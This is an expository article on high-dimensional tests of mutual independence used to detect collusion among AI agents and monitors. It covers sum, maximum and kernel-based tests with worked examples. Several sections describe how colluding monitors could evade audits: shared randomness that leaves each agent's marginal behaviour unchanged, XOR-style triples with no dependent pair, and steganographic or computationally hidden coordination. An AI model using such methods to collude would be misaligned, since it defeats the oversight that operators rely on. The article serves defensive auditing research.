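# Detecting coordination among AI agents with high-dimensional tests of mutual independence

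## Treating agents as variables and tasks as samples

A test of mutual independence checks whether several quantities vary independently of one another. Such tests go back to Karl Pearson's work around 1900, and biologists and financial analysts use them routinely. AI safety researchers have begun to apply related methods to groups of AI agents, which are programs, usually built on large language models, that carry out tasks with little human direction. The researchers are concerned about collusion, which is coordination among agents that their operators did not intend and that harms others or defeats oversight.

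Suppose two agents review code for security flaws and coordinate to let certain flaws through. Each can still reject as many submissions as an honest reviewer would, so an auditor who studies either one alone finds nothing odd. Coordination changes only how often the two approve the same submissions, which the auditor can notice only by looking at both agents together.

### Turning votes, bids and text into a table

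The auditor starts with a table that has one row for each of n tasks and one column for each of p agents. Each cell holds a number that records what that agent did on that task. The agents may do the tasks themselves, or they may be monitors, which are models that check the work of other models.

Votes can be recorded as zeros and ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models judge 1,000 items, each asking how one short text relates to another. Kohli wrote 1 where a judge disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators and 0 where it agreed, which gives a table of 1,000 rows and 9 columns. Scores and bids are already numbers, though the auditor may have to extract them from prose. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran sixty language-model agents through 200 rounds of a simulated auction and parsed a bid from each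 answer. It left out models that bid nearly the same amount every time, because a column that does not vary cannot show dependence on another. For longer text, the auditor needs a rule for producing numbers, such as recording whether an answer mentions a given flaw, and the test can detect only coordination that shows up in those numbers. The numbers can also come from a model's internal activations. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) scores each agent with a probe, a small classifier that reads these activations.

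Even minor coding choices matter. Kohli assigned random labels to the few unreadable answers. With a single default label, two judges that gave unreadable answers to the same item would have appeared to agree.

Here is an invented table in which four monitors vote on eight code submissions (1 = reject, 0 = approve):

| Submission | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 | Monitor 3 | Monitor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
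| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rejections | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Every monitor rejects half the submissions, and no column looks unusual. But monitors 2 and 4 cast the same vote all eight times.

### Independence, correlation and the decision to raise an alarm

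The marginal distribution of an agent describes how its outputs vary when we ignore all other agents. Here each monitor's marginal distribution is a half chance of rejecting. The joint distribution describes how often each combination of outputs occurs across all agents. Agents are mutually independent when the joint distribution equals the product of the marginals:

$$P(X_1 \le x_1, \ldots, X_p \le x_p) = P(X_1 \le x_1) \times \cdots \times P(X_p \le x_p).$$

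*Testing mutual independence in high dimension via distance covariance* (2016) states the same condition in words: any two disjoint subsets of the variables are independent of each other. If monitors 2 and 4 were independent, they would jointly reject about ½ × ½ = ¼ of the submissions, or two of the eight. They jointly reject four, while every other pair jointly rejects two.

Pairwise independence requires only that every two agents be independent. It is weaker than mutual independence because two agents' outputs can together determine a third's even when each pair of the three is independent.

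The usual measure of how two columns move together is Pearson's correlation coefficient. For agents i and j, with outputs $x_{ti}$ and $x_{tj}$ on task t and averages $\bar{x}_i$ and $\bar{x}_j$, it is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (x_{ti}-\bar{x}_i)(x_{tj}-\bar{x}_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_{ti}-\bar{x}_i)^2 \, \sum_t (x_{tj}-\bar{x}_j)^2}}.$$

Correlation runs from −1 to 1. Monitors 2 and 4 have a correlation of 1, and all other pairs have a correlation of 0. Independent agents have zero correlation in the long run, but dependent agents can too. For example, an agent that bids high whenever another bids either very high or very low can have zero correlation with it.

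A rank correlation uses only the order of the outputs, which keeps one enormous bid from dominating the result. Spearman's rho replaces each output with its rank within its column and then computes Pearson's coefficient. Kendall's tau compares, across all pairs of tasks, how often two agents order a pair the same way with how often they order it oppositely. When agents are independent, the distribution of a rank correlation does not depend on the marginal distributions, a property that Han, Chen and Liu (2014) use in *Distribution-Free Tests of Independence in High Dimensions*. However, their formulas assume that outputs never tie, and columns of zeros and ones consist almost entirely of ties.

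A test measures the evidence in the table against a default claim, called the null hypothesis. Han and colleagues' null hypothesis is that all p variables are mutually independent. The size of a test is the probability that it raises an alarm when the null hypothesis is true, and auditors often set it at 5 percent. Power is the probability of an alarm when the null hypothesis is false. The p-value (this p is not the number of agents) is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A test of size 5 percent raises an alarm when the p-value is 5 percent or less.

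The invented table shows why the auditor should test all the agents together. There are 70 ways to pick four submissions out of eight, so an independent monitor 4 that rejects four would match monitor 2 exactly with probability 1/70, or 1.4 percent. The auditor could report that p-value only if they had suspected these two monitors beforehand. If they searched all six pairs and then noticed the match, the relevant figure is the probability that at least one pair matches exactly, which is 8.3 percent and too high for an alarm. The problem grows quickly with the number of agents. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, and over 101 tasks Spearman's rho between independent agents has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the largest of the 4,950 values is typically near 0.4 by chance. Sum tests, which add up squared correlations over all pairs, and maximum tests, which use only the largest correlation,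 have thresholds that account for the number of pairs.

*The ASA Statement on p-Values*, by Wasserstein and Lazar, gives the American Statistical Association's cautions about interpreting such results. A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value casts doubt on the null hypothesis or on the assumptions behind the calculation, but the auditor cannot tell which from the p-value alone. With enough data, any effect, however tiny, produces a small p-value, so an auditor with a very long log of tasks should expect alarms over dependence too weak to matter.

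### Residuals

Honest agents quickly fail a test of independence on their raw outputs because they all face the same task. Every competent monitor rejects a submission with a glaring flaw and approves a harmless one, so their verdicts are correlated across tasks. It is more useful to test for conditional independence, which here means that the agents' outputs are independent once the auditor has accounted for the task.

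The standard way to allow for the task is to subtract a prediction. What remains of an agent's output after subtracting what the task and other public information predict is the residual. If a monitor rejects 90 percent of submissions of a certain kind, then a rejection leaves a residual of 0.1 and an approval leaves −0.9. For bids, Xu and colleagues write agent i's bid in round t as

$$b_{it} = \mu_t + a_i + \beta_i^{\top} x_t + \sigma\varepsilon_{it}.$$

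Here $\mu_t$ is whatever raises or lowers all bids in that round, $a_i$ is the agent's habitual level, and $\beta_i^{\top} x_t$ is the agent's own reaction to the public facts $x_t$. The last term is the part of the bid that public information does not explain. The auditor estimates the first three terms, subtracts them from the bid, and tests what is left.

Kohli used shuffling for the same purpose. Kohli sorted the items into three levels of difficulty, according to how much the human annotators disagreed, and then shuffled each judge's column within each level. This removes all dependence between judges except what difficulty creates. The average correlation was 0.060 in the shuffled tables and 0.391 in the real one, so difficulty measured this way produces some of the dependence but far from all of it. Three levels is a coarse measure, and using ten raised the share of the panel's lost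 accuracy that difficulty explained from 6.8 to 13.5 percent.

A residual therefore depends on what the auditor knows. Xu and colleagues showed this by computing residuals for three auditors of increasing strength. Agents running on different models had an average correlation of 0.023 when the auditor controlled for two of the six features of each order, and 0.0001 when the auditor controlled for all six along with their squares and interactions. The first auditor had mistaken a shared reaction to public facts for a link between agents. Agents that shared a base model still had a correlation of 0.053 under the strongest auditor.

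Subtracting a prediction can introduce errors, because a prediction with many adjustable terms can fit the noise in the rounds it is meant to explain. The strongest auditor therefore predicted each fifth of the rounds from the other four fifths. Subtracting the average output of all agents on each task is simpler, but it leaves every pair of residuals with a correlation of −1/(p−1) when the p agents are independent and equally variable. Subtracting the average also hides large conspiracies. If k of the p agents share a common push, it removes a fraction k/p of that push from their outputs, and all of it when every agent shares it. Subtracting a prediction removes only the task's effect on the expected output. If hard tasks make every agent's output more variable, the residuals can be uncorrelated but still dependent.

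### Dependence, coordination and harm

An alarm from a test on residuals indicates that the outputs depend on each other beyond what the auditor's prediction explains. It does not establish whether coordination caused the dependence, or whether any such coordination is harmful.

Rose and colleagues take "no collusion" as their null hypothesis, and the alternative is that at least one subgroup colludes. (Ten agents already form 1,013 possible subgroups of two or more.) Han and colleagues' null hypothesis is mutual independence. The two hypotheses coincide only if agents that are not coordinating have independent residuals. Often they do not, because agents may share a base model or a source of information that the auditor has overlooked. A test of independence will flag this "honest dependence" as readily as it flags collusion.

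Not all coordination is collusion. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, describe collusion as undesired cooperation and list the boundary between beneficial cooperation and harmful collusion among the field's open problems. Two agents that privately divide up a long job to avoid duplicating work are coordinating, and their operator would probably approve. Harm can also arise without coordination. Xu and colleagues describe two firms that unknowingly run their bidding agents on the same model. The bids move together without any agreement, and the seller receives less than it would from independent bidders.

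*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) turns these distinctions into test cases for collusion monitors. Its honest groups include some whose agents coordinate innocently over a private channel, some whose agents are told to collude but refuse, and some in which cost is an open reason to choose the option the colluders would have favoured. The first kind could well produce dependent outputs through harmless coordination, and the last could produce them without coordination or harm. An auditor needs evidence beyond the correlations, such as the agents' messages or a record of who gained, to distinguish these cases from collusion.

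### The assumption about rows

The tests described so far assume that the rows of the table are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each task is a fresh draw from the same joint distribution. This assumption allows any dependence between columns within a row, which the tests are designed to detect, but it rules out dependence between rows and changes in the agents' behaviour over the course of the table. Agents that remember earlier tasks can violate the assumption, as can an operator who updates a model halfway through.

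Copying each row of the invented table once, to make sixteen rows, changes the apparent chance of the match between monitors 2 and 4 from 1 in 70 to 1 in 12,870, even though the copies add no information. Chen and Liu (2017), in *Testing independence with high-dimensional correlated samples*, note how widely statistical methods rely on independent samples and advise checking that assumption before applying any method that needs it.

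### More agents than tasks

Textbook statistics assumes many rows and few columns, as in Kohli's table. With groups of agents, the columns can easily outnumber the rows. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) reports experiments with up to 512 agents working together, while the number of comparable tasks may be small because each one costs money or because the operator wants an answer before much damage occurs. Finance has long had the same problem. Bao, Hu and colleagues (2014), in *Test of Independence for High-dimensional Random Vectors Based on Block Correlation Matrices*, study 258 stocks over 64 trading days. This setting is now standard in statistics, and *Rank-Based Tests for Mutual Independence* (2026) allows p to be "substantially larger" than n.

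The classical likelihood-ratio test breaks down here. It collects all the correlations into a p × p matrix R and computes the determinant |R|, a single number that equals 1 when all correlations between different agents are zero and falls toward 0 as the columns become more predictable from one another. For normally distributed outputs, Jiang and Yang (2013), in *Central Limit Theorems for Classical Likelihood Ratio Tests for High-Dimensional Normal Distributions*, give the traditional statistic as

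$$-\left(n-1-\frac{2p+5}{6}\right)\log|R|,$$

which the auditor compares with a chi-square distribution with p(p−1)/2 degrees of freedom.

Once p reaches n, some columns must be exact combinations of the others. With only two tasks, for example, any two agents whose outputs vary have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, because a straight line passes through any two points. With 512 agents and 100 tasks, at most 99 columns can carry separate information. The determinant is then zero for honest and colluding agents alike, and its logarithm is undefined. Tests that invert the covariance matrix, the table of covariances from which the correlations come, also fail, because a matrix with determinant zero has no inverse.

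The traditional chi-square threshold becomes unreliable well before the number of variables, p, reaches the number of samples, n. Jiang and Yang used it, with a nominal size of 5 percent, to test whether three groups of variables were independent, simulating 100 samples of variables that were. The false alarm rate was 5.4 percent with 30 variables in total, 21.7 percent with 60, and 99.98 percent with 90. Their corrected threshold brought the rate at 90 variables back to 5.4 percent, but the test's power against one fixed pattern of weak correlation fell from 97.7 percent at 30 variables to 48.5 percent at 90, and the correction still requires more samples than variables. Sum and maximum tests avoid the determinant. They compute each correlation from only two columns, which an auditor can do however many other agents there are.

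## Proofs about what single-agent audits and pairwise tests miss

Auditing agents one at a time is easier than testing them together, which requires collecting every agent's outputs on the same tasks. But Xu and colleagues prove that single-agent audits cannot detect one kind of coordination, however long the auditor watches. Pairwise tests can also miss coordination, because three agents can coordinate while every pair of them remains independent.

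### Shared randomness behind normal marginals

The proof concerns residuals. Agent i's residual in round t, $\varepsilon_{it}$, has a marginal distribution $F_i$, and the residuals of honest agents are independent. The residuals of the k colluders keep the same marginal distributions but depend on one another:

$$\varepsilon_{it} = F_i^{-1}\big(\Phi(y_{it})\big), \qquad\text{where}\qquad y_{it} = \sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_{it} + \sqrt{\rho}\,z_t.$$

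Here $z_t$ is a standard normal variable that all the colluders share in round t, $e_{it}$ is a standard normal variable specific to agent i, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the variation is shared. This is a one-factor model.

The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so the weighted sum $y_{it}$ is standard normal for every ρ. Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function, converts the sum to a uniform draw between 0 and 1, and $F_i^{-1}$ converts that to a draw from $F_i$. The agents are independent when ρ = 0, and the colluders' residuals all rise and fall together when ρ = 1.

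If $z_t$ takes an independent value in every round, then agent i's residuals are independent draws from $F_i$, just as they are when the agent is honest. A test that uses only these residuals therefore raises an alarm with the same probability in both cases, so a test of size 5 percent has power 5 percent. More rounds or a different test statistic would not increase the power, because the residuals have the same distribution whether or not the agent is honest.

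Xu and colleagues checked this by simulating eight bidders, two of whom colluded. They applied six statistics to one bidder's residuals, covering the shape of the distribution and patterns over time, and corrected for multiple testing. At ρ = 1 and 20,000 rounds, the six tests together raised an alarm in 2 percent of trials, below the nominal 5 percent. A pairwise test on the same data had power 1.

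The theorem still applies when every agent is audited separately. If two colluders have identical residuals, two separate audits of size 5 percent raise at least one alarm in 5 percent of cases. For two honest agents the figure is 9.75 percent, because their false alarms are independent.

The theorem requires the marginal distributions to match the honest ones exactly, and the common component to be unrelated to the public facts in the agent's record and independent from round to round. Xu and colleagues tried a persistent component, in which each round's value is a fraction φ of the previous one plus new noise. One agent's residuals then became correlated with their own values a round earlier, with a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.23 at φ = 0.3, 0.40 at φ = 0.5 and 0.78 at φ = 0.9. At φ = 0.9, a test of the marginal distribution also rejected its null hypothesis, probably because the test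 assumes independent rounds.

A persistent signal is much harder to find when the agents are weakly coupled. Before the conversion to $F_i$, the autocorrelation is ρφ. Xu and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.05 between language-model agents on the same base model. With ρ = 0.05 and φ = 0.5, the autocorrelation is only 0.025, and it takes about 6,000 rounds to distinguish that from chance. Honest agents that remember earlier rounds can also have autocorrelated residuals, so autocorrelation alone is weak evidence of collusion.

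### When the coordination pays

Agents would have little reason to coordinate in this way if it earned them nothing. In a first-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so the seller receives the highest bid. The higher of two bids equals their average plus half the gap between them. If the marginals stay fixed, the expected average stays fixed too, and coordination can change the seller's revenue only through the gap. For two bids that are each uniform between 0 and 1:

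| How the bids vary | Expected gap | Expected highest bid |
|---|---|---|
| Together | 0 | 1/2 |
| Independently | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| In opposition | 1/2 | 3/4 |

A classical result is that, for any number of bidders with fixed marginal bid distributions, the expected highest bid is lowest when all the bids rise and fall together. Colluders who take turns bidding high push their bids apart, which raises the seller's revenue.

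A coalition whose members bid alike wins less often, so it does not automatically gain what the seller loses. Xu and colleagues find that the coalition does gain when the outside bidders' bids also have unexplained variation. In their simulations of two to five colluders facing up to six outsiders, the coalition's surplus rose and the seller's revenue fell in every configuration they checked at ρ = 0.9. With two colluders and two outsiders, for example, the coalition's chance of winning fell from 50.0 to 48.7 percent, but its surplus rose because it paid less when it won. This is a simulation result for one auction model, not a theorem.

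They also give a counterexample in which two colluders value the object at 1 and bid uniformly between 0 and 1, while an outsider always bids 0.9. At least one colluder beats the outsider in 19 percent of rounds if they bid independently, but in only 10 percent if they bid identically. Bidding identically lowers the coalition's expected surplus from 0.0093 to 0.0050 and also lowers the seller's revenue.

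Even when the group gains, each member could earn more by deviating from the arrangement. At ρ = 1, a colluder's best reply is to follow the common shift only halfway. If every member keeps adjusting this way, the shift halves each time and bidding returns to the competitive level. Agents that learn to maximise their own profit may therefore abandon the arrangement, while agents that move together only because they share a base model may continue to do so.

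An auditor might look for these missed profits with a regret audit, which estimates how much more an agent would have earned by systematically replacing its bids with others. The theorem about single histories does not cover regret audits, because they use auction outcomes, which depend on other agents' bids. But honest bidders with equally noisy bids also miss profits. In Xu and colleagues' calculations, the gain from deviating was 0.0193 for independent bidders and 0.0047 for colluders at ρ = 0.99, so a regret audit lenient enough to pass the honest bidders would also pass the colluders. They have no general proof of this, and the result depends on the variation in honest bids being unprofitable noise.

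Suppose an operator ships code only if two monitors approve it, and each monitor wrongly approves 10 percent of flawed submissions. Then 1 percent of flawed submissions get through if the monitors' errors are independent, and 10 percent get through if their errors always coincide, even though each monitor's error rate is the same in both cases.

### Three dependent agents with no dependent pair

One-factor collusion leaves correlated pairs, which a pairwise test can find given enough rounds. Other kinds of dependence leave none. Suppose monitors 1 and 2 each reject at random with probability one half, and monitor 3 rejects exactly when the first two disagree. Its vote is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of theirs. Four combinations are possible (1 = reject, 0 = approve):

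| Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 | Monitor 3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Any two columns contain each of the four possible pairs of votes once, so any two monitors are independent. But the three never all reject, and they all approve a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth expected if they were mutually independent. If the operator ships code only when all three approve, twice as much code ships as would with mutually independent monitors.

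A test of any one pair has power equal to its size here, for the same reason that a single-agent audit does. Combining the pairs in a sum or maximum test does not help, because over many rounds the three correlations have the same joint distribution as they would for independent monitors. Replacing correlation with a more sensitive measure of dependence between two agents would not help either. The rank-based tests of Zhao, Wang and Feng (2026) cover several such measures, including Hoeffding's D, which can detect relationships that neither rise nor fall steadily. But those tests still rely on pairwise statistics, as *A Note on the Finite-Exceedance Dependence Principle for Sum--Maximum Asymptotic Independence* (2026) points out. The terminology can also be confusing, because some authors use "mutual independence" to mean pairwise independence, according to *Dependence and dependence structures*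 (Böttcher, 2017).

Pairwise tests are enough when the outputs are jointly normal, because pairwise independence then implies mutual independence. But votes are not normal, and outputs that are each normal may not be jointly normal.

The auditor could test every triple. Among 200 agents there are 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 triples, which a computer can check quickly. The larger number of comparisons reduces power only modestly. If the auditor checks one specific pattern per triple, such as whether the number of rejections tends to be even, a 5 percent test requires a deviation of about 5.5 standard deviations, compared with 4.7 for pairs. Detecting dependence of the same strength then takes about 36 percent more rounds.

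Larger groups are the main obstacle. The same 200 agents form about 2 × 10¹⁶ groups of ten, and about 10⁶⁰ groups of all sizes. If there are fewer rounds than agents, some group will have an even number of rejections in every round, whatever the agents do. The same algebra made the determinant zero in the likelihood-ratio test.

### Measuring joint dependence directly

Some statistics compare the whole joint distribution with the product of the marginals, without listing groups. One widely used example is dHSIC, the d-variable Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. *Kernel-based Tests for Joint Independence* (Pfister, Bühlmann and colleagues, 2016) developed it into a practical test. dHSIC uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two outputs are. For votes, the score is 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. For numbers, the score is usually a bell-shaped function of their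 difference.

Write $K_j(s,t)$ for the similarity between agent j's outputs in rounds s and t. The statistic is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{s,t}\prod_{j=1}^{p}K_j(s,t)\;+\;\prod_{j=1}^{p}\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{s,t}K_j(s,t)\;-\;\frac{2}{n}\sum_{s}\prod_{j=1}^{p}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}K_j(s,t).$$

For votes, the first term is the share of pairs of rounds in which every agent repeats its vote. The second is what that share would be if the agents were independent. The third is a cross term that makes the total a squared distance between the two distributions.

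In the XOR example, two random rounds match on all three votes with probability 1/4. Each monitor's own vote matches half the time, so if the monitors were independent, all three votes would match with probability 1/8. In the long run, the statistic is 1/4 + 1/8 − 2/8 = 1/8. For any two monitors, it is 1/4 + 1/4 − 2/4 = 0. With a suitable kernel, the long-run value is zero only when the agents are mutually independent.

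The auditor sets the threshold by repeatedly shuffling each agent's column separately, as Kohli did within levels of difficulty, and recomputing the statistic. The p-value is the share of all tables, real and shuffled, whose statistic is at least as large as the real table's. This controls the false alarm rate at any sample size if the rounds are i.i.d. Pfister and colleagues also tried a faster threshold based on a gamma distribution. With ten independent variables and 100 samples, it gave false alarms 40 percent of the time at a nominal level of 5 percent.

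For a fixed number of agents, the power of the dHSIC test against any dependence approaches 1 as the sample size n grows. Pfister and colleagues proved this for resampling each column with replacement, and *Consistency of permutation tests for HSIC and dHSIC* (2020) extends the result to shuffling. In one of Pfister and colleagues' simulations, the signs of three normal variables followed an XOR-like rule, and the test had power 1 with 100 samples. With a very wide Gaussian kernel, however, dHSIC is approximately a sum of pairwise terms, and the test loses its power against this pattern.

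Chakraborty and Zhang (2017), in *Distance Metrics for Measuring Joint Dependence with Application to Causal Inference*, let the auditor choose how much weight pairs receive. Their joint distance covariance uses $U_j$, a centred measure of how close agent j's outputs are in two independent rounds:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{j=1}^{p}(U_j+c)\Big]-c^p.$$

Multiplying out the product gives one term for every group of two or more agents, and a group of m agents has weight $c^{p-m}$. The auditor gets all $2^p-p-1$ terms from one product per pair of rounds. Increasing c gives pairs more weight relative to larger groups. In Chakraborty and Zhang's simulations, c = 2 gave more power against correlated normal variables, while c = 0.5 gave more against triples with no dependent pair. An auditor who does not know how the agents are colluding cannot know which value of c to choose. Extreme outputs can also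 dominate the test because it uses raw distances, a problem that *Distribution-free joint independence testing and robust independent component analysis using optimal transport* (2022) addresses with a rank-based version.

### What joint measures lose as agents are added

These formulas take little compute, but they can lose most of their power as p grows. Suppose 20 monitors vote on 1,000 submissions, each rejecting half, and three of them follow the XOR rule. Of the 499,500 pairs of submissions, an average of about 1 would match on all 20 votes, compared with about 0.5 if all the monitors were independent. An auditor could not reliably distinguish these cases from one table of votes, but would need only a few rounds if testing just those three monitors. Pfister and colleagues also set their estimate to zero when there are fewer than 2p rounds, so 200 agents require at least 400.

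Böttcher describes the same problem for total distance multivariance, which is closely related to joint distance covariance and adds up the dependence in every group. One strongly dependent group can go undetected among the many independent ones. As a partial remedy, Böttcher proposes adding up the dependence only in groups of a chosen size. For triples, the auditor can compute the total from sums, squares and cubes, without calculating each triple separately.

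Adding up the evidence over all triples still dilutes the signal from a single strongly dependent triple. If 200 agents cast fair votes and three of them form a perfect XOR triple, the total needs about 2,700 rounds to have a 50 percent chance of raising an alarm at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Testing each triple separately and using the most extreme result takes 26 rounds. The total does better when many triples are weakly dependent.

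No choice of statistic removes the problem entirely, even when the null hypothesis is as simple as fair, independent bits. *On closeness to k-wise uniformity* (O'Donnell and Zhao, 2018) studies this case and cites a proof by Paninski that detecting every substantial departure from it takes on the order of $2^{p/2}$ samples for $p$ agents. That is about 1,000 samples for 20 agents and 10³⁰ for 200. If the auditor looks only for departures that show up in groups of at most $m$ agents, the requirement drops to roughly $p^{m/2}$, ignoring logarithms and constants, which is about 2,800 for triples among 200 agents. These figures are for the worst case, in which the dependence may be spread thinly over a huge number of groups. A particular conspiracy, such as the XOR triple, can be far easier to find.

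It is unclear how often variables are jointly dependent in practice when every pair is independent. Böttcher reports statistically significant higher-order dependence in more than 350 datasets but does not establish what causes it. A shared base model is an obvious source of correlation between pairs of AI agents, while an exact XOR pattern would probably have to be designed or come from an unusual shared rule.

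### Hidden messages and coordinated actions

Agents that coordinate may also communicate secretly. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that use steganography, which means hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content. Steganography theory has a result much like the one about single-agent audits. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, call a scheme perfectly secure if content with a hidden message has exactly the same probability distribution as content without one, so no statistical test of that content can reliably detect the message. The definition in *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) requires the distributions to match for whole sequences of every length, so reading a longer transcript does not help.

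These results cover only the content that carries the message, not what the recipient does afterwards. If one monitor secretly tells another how it will vote, and the second votes the same way, their votes become dependent however well they hid the message. An auditor who tests the votes can detect the dependence without finding the message.

Comparing the messages with the votes may not work, because if the agents share a secret key, the visible text can be independent of the hidden message for anyone without the key. The text, key and hidden message then form a triple like the XOR example, but the auditor's data has no column for the key.

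Coordination does not always change the joint distribution that the auditor tests. Two monitors could approve the same number of submissions together as before but now include the flawed ones. The table of votes would look the same, so the auditor would need a column recording which submissions were flawed to detect the change. Colluders could also be no more dependent on each other than honest agents already are. If the joint distribution of everything the auditor records matches the honest one, no test of those records can detect the collusion, just as no test can detect it in a perfectly secure transcript.

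Even when the distributions differ, finding the difference may take too much computation. *Provably Secure Universal Steganographic Systems* distinguishes schemes that are statistically undetectable from schemes that are hidden only from tests that run in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Joint tests could face the second kind of limit. An auditor can solve linear equations to find a group that always casts an even number of rejections. If the group breaks the pattern in some rounds, the search becomes much harder, and cryptographers have built schemes on the assumption that no fast method exists for it.

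Xu and colleagues do not claim that their colluders are hidden in this computational sense, and the correlated pairs in their model are easy to find. Whether profitable coordination could be hidden this way depends on what the auditor can measure. If dependence between agents lowers a seller's revenue, the auditor can compare the average highest bid with its average after shuffling each agent's residuals across rounds. Given enough i.i.d. rounds, this comparison detects the dependence. An auditor who cannot measure the harm, for example because nobody knows which submissions were flawed, cannot use this kind of test.

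## How the sum, maximum and combined tests work

An auditor who cannot measure the harm from coordination can still test for dependence between agents. In the main tests for large groups, the auditor computes a measure of dependence for each of the N = p(p−1)/2 pairs among p agents, merges the N values into one statistic, and compares it with its null distribution (its distribution when all the agents are independent).

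A test of size 5 percent on 200 agents and 100 tasks covers 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs of agents. Honest agents will produce thousands of correlations above 0.1 or below −0.1 by chance, and the null distribution accounts for this.

### The sum test

Schott proposed the sum test in 2005 for normally distributed data. It adds up the squared Pearson correlations of all pairs, so positive and negative correlations cannot cancel. Leung and Drton (2015), in *Testing independence in high dimensions with sums of rank correlations*, replaced Pearson's coefficient with rank correlations, which removes the need for normal data. With Spearman's rho, the statistic is

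$$S=\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}^2 .$$

For two independent agents, ρ has mean 0 and variance 1/(n−1), so the null mean of S is N/(n−1). Leung and Drton prove that as p and n both grow, at whatever relative speed,

$$\frac{n}{p}\left(S-\frac{N}{n-1}\right)$$

approaches a standard normal distribution. The standard deviation of S is therefore about p/n.

The proof must account for overlapping pairs, such as ρ₁₂ and ρ₁₃, which both involve agent 1. If we reorder the tasks so that agent 1's ranks run from 1 to n, ρ₁₂ depends only on agent 2's reordered ranks and ρ₁₃ only on agent 3's, and these are independent under the null hypothesis. Leung and Drton add the agents one at a time, summing each new agent's squared correlations with the earlier agents after subtracting 1/(n−1) from each. Under the null hypothesis, each new term has an expected value of zero regardless of the earlier agents' ranks. The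 running total is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value is its current one, and a central limit theorem for martingales gives the normal limit.

In the example, the null mean is 19,900/99 = 201.01. The approximate standard deviation is 200/100 = 2, and an exact formula from Zhao, Wang and Feng gives 1.99. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 with probability 5 percent. Using the exact value, the auditor therefore raises an alarm when S is more than 1.645 standard deviations, or 3.28, above its null mean, which puts the threshold at 204.29.

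This threshold is only 1.6 percent above the null mean, so a small error in the mean can greatly change the false alarm rate. *Adaptive L-tests for high dimensional independence* (Zhao and Ma, 2026) gives the mean of Schott's statistic as N/n, which is 199 here, instead of N/(n−1). An auditor who used that formula would raise false alarms about 27 percent of the time. Zhao and Ma's comparisons are unaffected, because they set the thresholds by simulation.

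Leung and Drton also consider adding up the correlations without squaring them. This suits an auditor who expects colluders' behavior to be positively correlated. It would do badly against colluders who take turns, because their negative correlations could cancel positive ones elsewhere.

### The maximum test

Jiang introduced the maximum test in 2004, in *The asymptotic distributions of the largest entries of sample correlation matrices*, using Pearson correlations. Jiang assumed that the number of variables grows in proportion to the number of samples, as Li and Rosalsky (2006) recount in *Some strong limit theorems for the largest entries of sample correlation matrices*. Han and colleagues extended the test to Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau and allowed far more variables than samples, provided that log p is small compared with $n^{1/3}$. For a test of size α based on Spearman's rho,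 the auditor raises an alarm when

$$(n-1)\max_{i<j}\rho_{ij}^2\;\ge\;4\log p-\log\log p-\log(8\pi)-2\log\log\frac{1}{1-\alpha},$$

where the logarithms are natural.

The formula comes from counting how many pairs should cross a threshold by chance. For independent agents, (n−1)ρ² behaves roughly like the square of a standard normal variable, which has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. If $q(t)$ is the probability that such a variable exceeds t, then about $N q(t)$ pairs cross t on average. When crossings are rare, their number approximately follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability that no pair crosses is about $e^{-Nq(t)}$. Setting $t = 4\log p - \log\log p + y$ and letting p grow turns this into

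$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\sqrt{8\pi}}\,e^{-y/2}\right).$$

This is a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for the largest of many random values. Setting it equal to 1 − α and solving for y gives the threshold.

For 200 agents, the four terms on the right of the formula are 21.193, −1.667, −3.224 and +5.940, which add up to 22.242. Dividing by 99 gives 0.2247, and the square root is 0.474. The auditor raises an alarm if any pair has a Spearman correlation above 0.474 or below −0.474.

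The Gumbel approximation converges slowly. *Joint limiting laws for high-dimensional independence tests* (Li and Xue, 2015) recommends stopping one step earlier and using $e^{-Nq(t)}$ with the exact chi-square probability. In the example, this only moves the threshold from 0.474 to 0.473. Treating ρ as normal causes a larger error. With only 100 tasks, very large correlations are rarer than the normal approximation implies, so the test raises fewer false alarms than intended. A threshold near 0.45 would bring the false alarm rate up to 5 percent.

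The auditor can find that threshold by simulation, as Han and colleagues mention. The auditor fills 200 columns with random orderings of the numbers 1 to 100, records the largest correlation between any two columns, and repeats this many times. The threshold is the value that only 5 percent of the runs exceed. It works for any 200 agents and 100 tasks, as long as outputs never tie.

### Dependence that neither rises nor falls

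Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients measure whether one agent's output tends to rise or fall as another's rises, so they can miss other kinds of dependence. Drton, Han and Shi (2018), in *High-dimensional consistent independence testing with maxima of rank correlations*, build maximum tests from measures that can detect these other kinds.

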